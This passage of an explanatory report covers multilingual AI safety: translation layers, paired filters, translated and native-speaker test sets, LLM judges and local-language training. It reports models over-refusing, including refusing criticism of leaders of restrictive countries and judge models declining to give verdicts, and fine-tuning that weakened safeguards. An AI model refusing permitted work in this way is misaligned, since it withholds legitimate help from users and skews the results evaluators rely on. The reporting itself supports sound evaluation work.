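The case for consistency is strongest for facts. Whether a war has begun doesn't depend on who is asking, and ADL argues that a model that can explain something accurately in English should be able to do the same in Persian. Differences that come from censorship are especially hard to defend. Waight and colleagues warn that a model can turn state-controlled news into text that seems objective. Users who ask only in Chinese can't see that English speakers get a different answer.

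Advice about local customs, such as weddings, funerals or how to address a mother-in-law, would be worse if it were the same everywhere. Even on larger questions, Buyl and colleagues doubt that anyone can define a neutral position, and they worry that attempts to enforce one would invite political abuse. They prefer a variety of models, including locally built ones, with more openness about the choices behind them. From this point of view, a translation layer that gives everyone the values of an English answer isn't neutral either, because it could spread American assumptions to people who never chose to use English.

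Safety rules should be consistent across languages, but applying some of them requires local knowledge. A rule against helping someone poison a neighbour should apply in every language, but a model can apply a rule against slurs only if it knows which words are slurs in that language. ADL makes a similar distinction. It wants the model to use what it knows about antisemitism in both languages, but it doesn't want developers to police ordinary Persian, and it accepts that people will disagree about where a cultural norm ends and a harmful trope begins.

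The hardest disagreements are about moral and political questions on which societies differ, such as how much adult children owe their parents. Some people think a model should reflect its users' community and so answer differently in different places, while others want it to give its best judgement everywhere, perhaps with an explanation of how local views differ. Surveys can show what people in a country believe, but not which approach a model should take. A model that follows the majority view in a survey may also serve dissenters and minorities badly.

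Even people who want a model's answers to vary by place have little reason to want the prompt's language to determine how they vary. A Persian speaker may live in Tehran or Los Angeles, and may support the Iranian government or have fled from it. The evidence that models match human judgements best in English also suggests that changing languages often adds error without making answers fit local values better. The user's description of their situation would be a better basis for adapting an answer.

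Giving a model information about the country creates a different risk, because the model may start to apply that country's censorship. Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for material criticising political leaders (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). The models refused 34% of the requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer ones. The testers were in Australia, where those restrictions didn't apply. One refusal from Llama 4 Maverick included the reason that criticising government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

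## How should a multilingual product be built and tested?

A multilingual product is likely to be safer if it keeps the user's original message alongside any translation, and if its developers test the complete system on messages like those its users write. Both add cost, and extra filters also block more messages that are harmless. Most of the evidence comes from tests of individual components, because few studies compare complete products.

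### Keep the original beside the translation

A translation layer can pass on the user's original words along with the translation. A model that reads both can sometimes repair a mistake, as ASHABot did when a question about a baby's breathing reached it as a question about a mother-in-law. A filter can check both versions. A human reviewer who speaks the language can tell whether a strange or threatening phrase came from the user or the translator. Moderators who saw Tamil posts only in English could not do this.

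Giving the model both the original text and its translation costs more and adds some delay, because the model has more text to process. Including the original may also bring back language effects that translation would have reduced, such as more favourable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese. No study has measured how paired input affects refusal, so a team should compare the original, the translation and the pair on its own model. The team should also log both texts, because it can't investigate a mistranslation later from the translation alone.

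### Identify languages within a message

One language label per message is too coarse when people mix languages. Gupta and colleagues count labelling words and spans (stretches of text in one language) among the basic tasks for mixed text. In "Yeh kaam easy hai", span labels would mark "easy" as English and the rest as romanised Urdu. The product could then choose a translator that handles both.

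The translator should still receive the whole sentence, because the Urdu words alone leave out the one word that describes what the task is like. Span labelling also needs its own software, since Gupta and colleagues find that prompted language models often do worse at it than models trained for the job. Short words and names will still cause errors. When the label is uncertain, the product can send the message to the filters for both likely languages, though this adds a check.

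Replies need their own label too, since models sometimes answer in a different language from the question.

### Convert romanised text with care

There is conflicting advice on romanising text. Gupta and colleagues recommend converting other scripts into Latin letters, or giving the model both versions, because tokenisers often break non-Latin words into meaningless pieces. They cite research on accuracy in labelling and classification tasks. Safety results favour the native script. Llama-3.1-8B refused far fewer Hindi requests when they were written in Latin letters, and Khullar and colleagues found that the models they tested sorted romanised health messages better after conversion to the native script.

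A product shouldn't romanise a message (convert it to Latin letters) before a safety check unless the team's own tests support doing so. When a message arrives in Latin letters, converting it to the native script and keeping the original is better supported. Conversion will sometimes pick the wrong word because users shorten and vary their spellings. The filter can then fall back on the original, but only if the team has tested the filter on romanised text.

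### Running two filters

An operator can run one filter on the original message and another on its English translation, then block the message if either flags it. Suppose the filter on the original has a recall of 70% and wrongly flags 4% of harmless messages, while the filter on the translation has a recall of 75% and wrongly flags 3%. If their errors are independent, then

combined recall = 1 − (0.30 × 0.25) = 92.5%

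combined false alarms = 1 − (0.96 × 0.97) ≈ 6.9%

The table applies these invented rates to 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Rule | Harmful messages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 700 | 3,960 |
| Translation only | 750 | 2,970 |
| Block if either filter flags | 925 | about 6,800 |
| Block only if both flag | 525 | about 120 |

Blocking on either flag catches 175 more harmful messages than the translation filter alone, but adds about 3,840 false alarms, or about 22 for each additional harmful message caught.

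Real filters rarely fail independently. Developers may have trained both on the same English examples, and a new slur or a politely worded request can get past both. The gain depends on how many harmful messages both filters catch:

combined recall = 0.70 + 0.75 − share caught by both

If their errors are independent, the two filters both catch the same 52.5% of harmful messages. If that overlap is 63% instead, combined recall falls to 82%, only 7 points above the translation filter alone. If the translation filter catches everything the other filter does, the other filter adds nothing. False alarms can overlap too, which would reduce their total, but a team can't assume they overlap as much as the misses do. If only the misses overlap, each extra catch in the 82% case comes with about 55 extra false alarms. A team can measure both overlaps by running the two filters on the same labelled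 messages and counting the misses and false alarms they share.

These false alarms mostly affect people who write in languages other than English, because an English message needs only one check. At the rates above, someone who sends 20 harmless messages has a 46% chance of at least one wrongful block from the translation filter alone, and a 76% chance from the two checks combined. These figures assume that errors are spread evenly. In practice, people who use a dialect or have good reason to mention dangerous subjects will be wrongly blocked more often.

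A less strict rule is to block a message only when both filters flag it, and to review it more closely when only one does. If the filters' errors are independent, about 7,100 messages would get a single flag, and 400 of those would be harmful. At one minute per message, human reviewers would need about 118 hours to check them all, so a small service may have to let a stronger model do most of the reviewing.

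### Ask the user or pass the message to a person

Several signs of a doubtful translation are easy to detect, such as a refusal from the translator, a passage still in the original language, disagreement between two translators, or a missing or changed number. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* compared the numbers in maths problems before and after translation, using software to convert local digits to a common form first. At least 98.6% of the numbers were preserved in every language. The same check could catch a missing dose in a patient's message, but not a change from "before meals" to "after meals".

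When a translation looks doubtful, the product can ask a short question in the user's language. A farmer whose "mushroom" was translated as "mosquitoes" could quickly answer "Are you asking about mosquitoes?" But translating the text back into the user's language can hide some mistakes. ASHABot's translator turned "ASHA" into "hope", and translating "hope" back into Hindi could have produced "asha" again. The health worker would then have confirmed a mistranslated question.

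A clarifying question also adds delay, so the product should send a possible emergency straight to a person and give basic emergency advice in the meantime. This works only if someone is available to answer, and the nurse-midwives who received questions from ASHABot seldom supplied a consensus answer.

### Translated test sets

Translating English tests is the main way to create safety tests in other languages. Lemofouet and colleagues found in their review that translation has repeatedly changed the meaning of requests and made safety labels misleading. A model that answers a harmful request softened by translation looks less safe than it is, while a garbled translation may make a model look safer than it is.

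Reasoning-guided translation is meant to reduce translation errors. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation*, a reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote three sets of instructions for translators. One focused on format, one on the purpose and harmfulness of each request, and one on natural wording. The researchers tried each set with five translation models on 70 Thai items. They then used GPT-5-mini, with the instructions focused on purpose and harmfulness, to translate seven English collections into 11 languages.

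GPT-5-mini produced 68 valid outputs out of 70, while GPT-5.1 produced all 70, but the projected cost of the whole collection with GPT-5-mini was about $97, compared with $145 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5-mini took a median of 10.9 seconds per item, which is acceptable for building a test set but too slow for a spoken service with a five-second response target.

Software then checked whether each output was complete. In the two collections where the researchers tracked repairs, 978 translations failed. GPT-4o translated those items again from the original English, and after several attempts only four of 6,820 were missing. Without this step, a team whose translator refused the most harmful requests could get a milder test in Thai than in English.

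Some items passed the format checks without being translated. The text was still in English in 1.2% of the items and in 3.6% of those in XSTest. Such items make a model look as safe in another language as it is in English.

The researchers also checked whether requests remained harmful after translation, and the result depended heavily on the method. When another model, Gemma-3-12B, labelled each version separately, it judged 6.7% of the requests it had labelled harmful in English to be harmless in translation. When it compared each translation with the English, it judged that 99.6% of translations kept their meaning.

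Neither figure is a reliable error rate. Gemma agreed with the original labels on only 88.7% of the English requests, so many of the changed labels could be its own mistakes. Its accuracy on translations was at most 3.5 points lower, which suggests that translation itself changed fewer labels than 6.7% implies. Model judges also tend to be lenient when they compare translations, so 99.6% is probably too high. Automatic quality scores don't resolve this uncertainty. They aren't comparable across languages, so Bengali's average of 0.86 and Arabic's 0.81 don't show that the Bengali translations are better.

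A human check of 15 items per language is still under way. Even if reviewers find no errors in one language, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18% (at 95% confidence). A team would need to check about 300 items and find no errors to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%.

### What native speakers add

Azime and colleagues involved native speakers at nearly every stage of building AfriGuard, a test set with about 2,000 requests in each of ten African languages. The team drew up ten categories of harm with advice from experts on AI policy in Africa. The team then used Grok 3 to write scenarios for particular countries, such as one in which a fraudster poses as an aid agency for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They chose Grok partly because other models' safeguards sometimes blocked sensitive scenarios.

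Grok generated two harmless requests and two harmful ones for each scenario. In the Goma scenario, one harmless request is about how to register a charity there. The harmless and harmful requests share a setting, so a filter can't score well just by reacting to words such as "refugee".

Three people from the relevant country rated each scenario for plausibility and cultural accuracy. They accepted nearly all the scenarios in nine of the ten language groups, but only about 85% in Wolof, the language with the least web text. An automatic check would probably have missed scenarios that were fluent but wrong for Senegal. Native speakers also labelled the requests and corrected unnatural wording and changes in intent in the Google translations.

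The labellers agreed unanimously on 98.8% of the safe and unsafe labels. This is unusually high, probably because labellers in languages with low agreement were asked to recheck their work, and because Grok was told to write harmful requests that were "highly dangerous or illegal", which left few borderline cases. Real messages will be harder, and they will contain slang, unusual spellings and mixed languages that Grok's English originals lack.

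This work is expensive. AfriGuard needed 30 annotators and ten language coordinators, all trained and paid by the team. They could take breaks and get support when they handled disturbing material.

### Judges trained mainly in English

Most large tests use a language model to judge the replies, and some models refuse to judge them. Azime and colleagues counted how often three candidate judges failed to return a verdict on harmful requests.

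| Judge | No verdict, English | No verdict, African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Gemini's figures are the clearest example of the danger of discarding missing verdicts. A team that did so would lose over a third of the harmful requests in African languages but few in English, and the remaining requests would no longer be comparable across languages. A report should therefore give the number of missing verdicts for each language.

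Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as their judge and asked native speakers to check samples of its labels. The speakers agreed with 92% to 96% of the labels in Amharic and Swahili and 87% to 90% in Yoruba. Agreement would probably have been lower if they had labeled the samples themselves without seeing the judge's labels. Gupta and colleagues recommend comparing a judge's labels with those of bilingual people before trusting it. Because agreement was lower in Yoruba, this comparison is probably worth doing separately for each language.

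Specialised refusal detectors can also mislead. An existing multilingual detector, which had no training in African languages and read only the first 512 tokens, had an F1 score below 70. It found few refusals in most of the ten languages, probably in part because it missed some. A new detector trained on AfriGuard scored above 90.

That score should be interpreted cautiously, however, because every harmful request in the AfriGuard data comes with a refusal and every harmless one with a helpful answer. The detector reads both the request and the reply, so it could score well by recognising harmful requests and ignoring the replies. It might then label a harmful answer as a refusal. A better test would also include harmful requests that a model carried out and harmless ones that it refused.

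Limits on reply length create another bias. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation* capped replies to safety requests at 768 tokens. Many other languages need more tokens than English for the same content, so the cap cut off more of their replies. A truncated harmful answer is less useful and gets a lower harm score, which can make a model look safer in those languages.

### A third label

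Testers need a label for replies that neither refuse nor help, like the "confused" replies that volunteers found in Tiny Aya. Azime and colleagues call such replies "incidental non-assistance" and don't count them as safe behaviour, because the model has shown no sign of recognising the danger.

The label is most useful for models with a poor command of the language. Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.4 out of 100 for language quality in African languages, compared with 74.1 in English, which means many of its replies in African languages may be neither refusals nor useful help. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2 in African languages and 99.0 in English.

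A third label, for unclear replies, also helps a team judge an upgrade. Suppose an old model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests, carries out 5 and gives 55 unclear replies. A new one refuses 60, carries out 30 and gives 10 unclear replies. A team that recorded only refusals would approve the new model because its refusal rate rose by 20 points, and wouldn't notice that it carries out six times as many harmful requests.

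### Test the whole pipeline

A product can fail even if its translator, model and filter each pass separate tests, because each component receives errors from the one before it. The most informative test takes real messages, used with permission and stripped of personal details, and runs them through the whole product to the final reply in the user's language. For a voice service, the test should start with recordings.

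Bilingual staff can prepare three versions of each message: the user's original, a version in one language and its usual script, and a careful human translation into English. The English version shows how the model and filter behave when the translation is good. If they handle it well but the complete product fails on the original, the fault is probably in speech recognition, language identification or translation.

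Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the gap in performance between mixed-language messages and matched messages in a single language. They also recommend separating results by script, how often the writer switches languages and where the switches occur. Averages can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a filter labels 95% of Hindi messages correctly in Devanagari and 60% in Latin letters. On a test set with 80% Devanagari messages, its accuracy is 88%. On the Indian maternal health service, where 83% of Hindi messages were in Latin letters, its accuracy would be about 66%.

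Few real messages are harmful, so native speakers will have to write some of the harmful test messages, phrasing them as users would. The test also needs plenty of harmless messages with alarming words, to measure over-refusal. The team should run each harmful request several times, because replies vary, and repeat the whole test whenever it changes a component, including the translator.

### Train models and filters in users' languages

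Safety training in the languages people use can reduce the need for translation. Azime and colleagues trained two small models on about 46,000 examples from AfriGuard and a larger set covering more countries. The plain version of the training paired each request with a good answer or a refusal. The structured version also taught the model to label the request as safe or unsafe and name the type of harm before replying. GPT-5.6 Sol then gave the replies in the ten African languages scores out of 100.

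| Model | Training | Safety | Cultural understanding | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | None | 50.5 | 58.2 | 39.4 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | Plain | 73.9 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | Structured | 38.5 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | None | 50.3 | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Plain | 68.7 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Structured | 66.4 | 42.6 | 46.0 |

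Plain training made both models safer, partly by replacing unclear replies with proper refusals. But it lowered AfriqueQwen's score for cultural understanding by about 10 points, and structured training made that model worse on every measure. The gains may also be smaller in a real product, because Grok wrote the test requests and much of the training data in the same way. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 for safety without this training, so switching to a stronger model may help more.

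Filters may be an easier place to start. Azime and colleagues trained one with only 270 million parameters, small enough to run on original messages with little compute, and it was competitive with much larger filters. Lemofouet and colleagues report similar success with LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore trained on local text, including Singlish, which mixes English with other languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services, but adding directly translated training data made it worse.

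Training can also make a model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which teaching a model a new language weakened its safeguards, even though all the examples were harmless. In another study, models learned refusals from a stronger model, but ambiguous examples raised unsafe compliance by up to 16.6 percentage points. A team that improves its model's Swahili should therefore retest refusals in both Swahili and English.

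### The US rule on machine translation in health care

US health programmes that receive federal money have a legal duty to check some machine translations. The duty comes from regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in those programmes. Under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a machine translation "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

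Discharge instructions clearly fall under this rule, and a chatbot's answer about a patient's medicine probably does too. A doctor's approval of the English answer would not meet the requirement unless the doctor was also a qualified translator and checked the translation. This review is hard to fit into a live chat, so a hospital could have translations of common answers reviewed in advance and pass other critical questions to qualified bilingual staff. When a spoken conversation requires interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter.

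The translation rule remained in place after a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concerned gender identity in October 2025. The Federal Register notice (2026) doesn't list the section on translation among those parts and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. The section was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026.

A change later that month makes enforcement less certain. National Health Law Program (2025) explained that Section 1557 and the health department's rules under Title VI, an older civil rights law, both prohibited unintentional discrimination against people with limited English. On 23 July, the department announced that it was ending Title VI liability for policies that have a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory purpose (HHS, 2026). The change took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates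 Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

That change concerns the Title VI regulations, while the duty to review translations comes from the Section 1557 regulations, so the change doesn't appear to remove the duty. It could still affect how the department handles complaints about language access. A US health provider should check the current regulations before relying on unreviewed translation.
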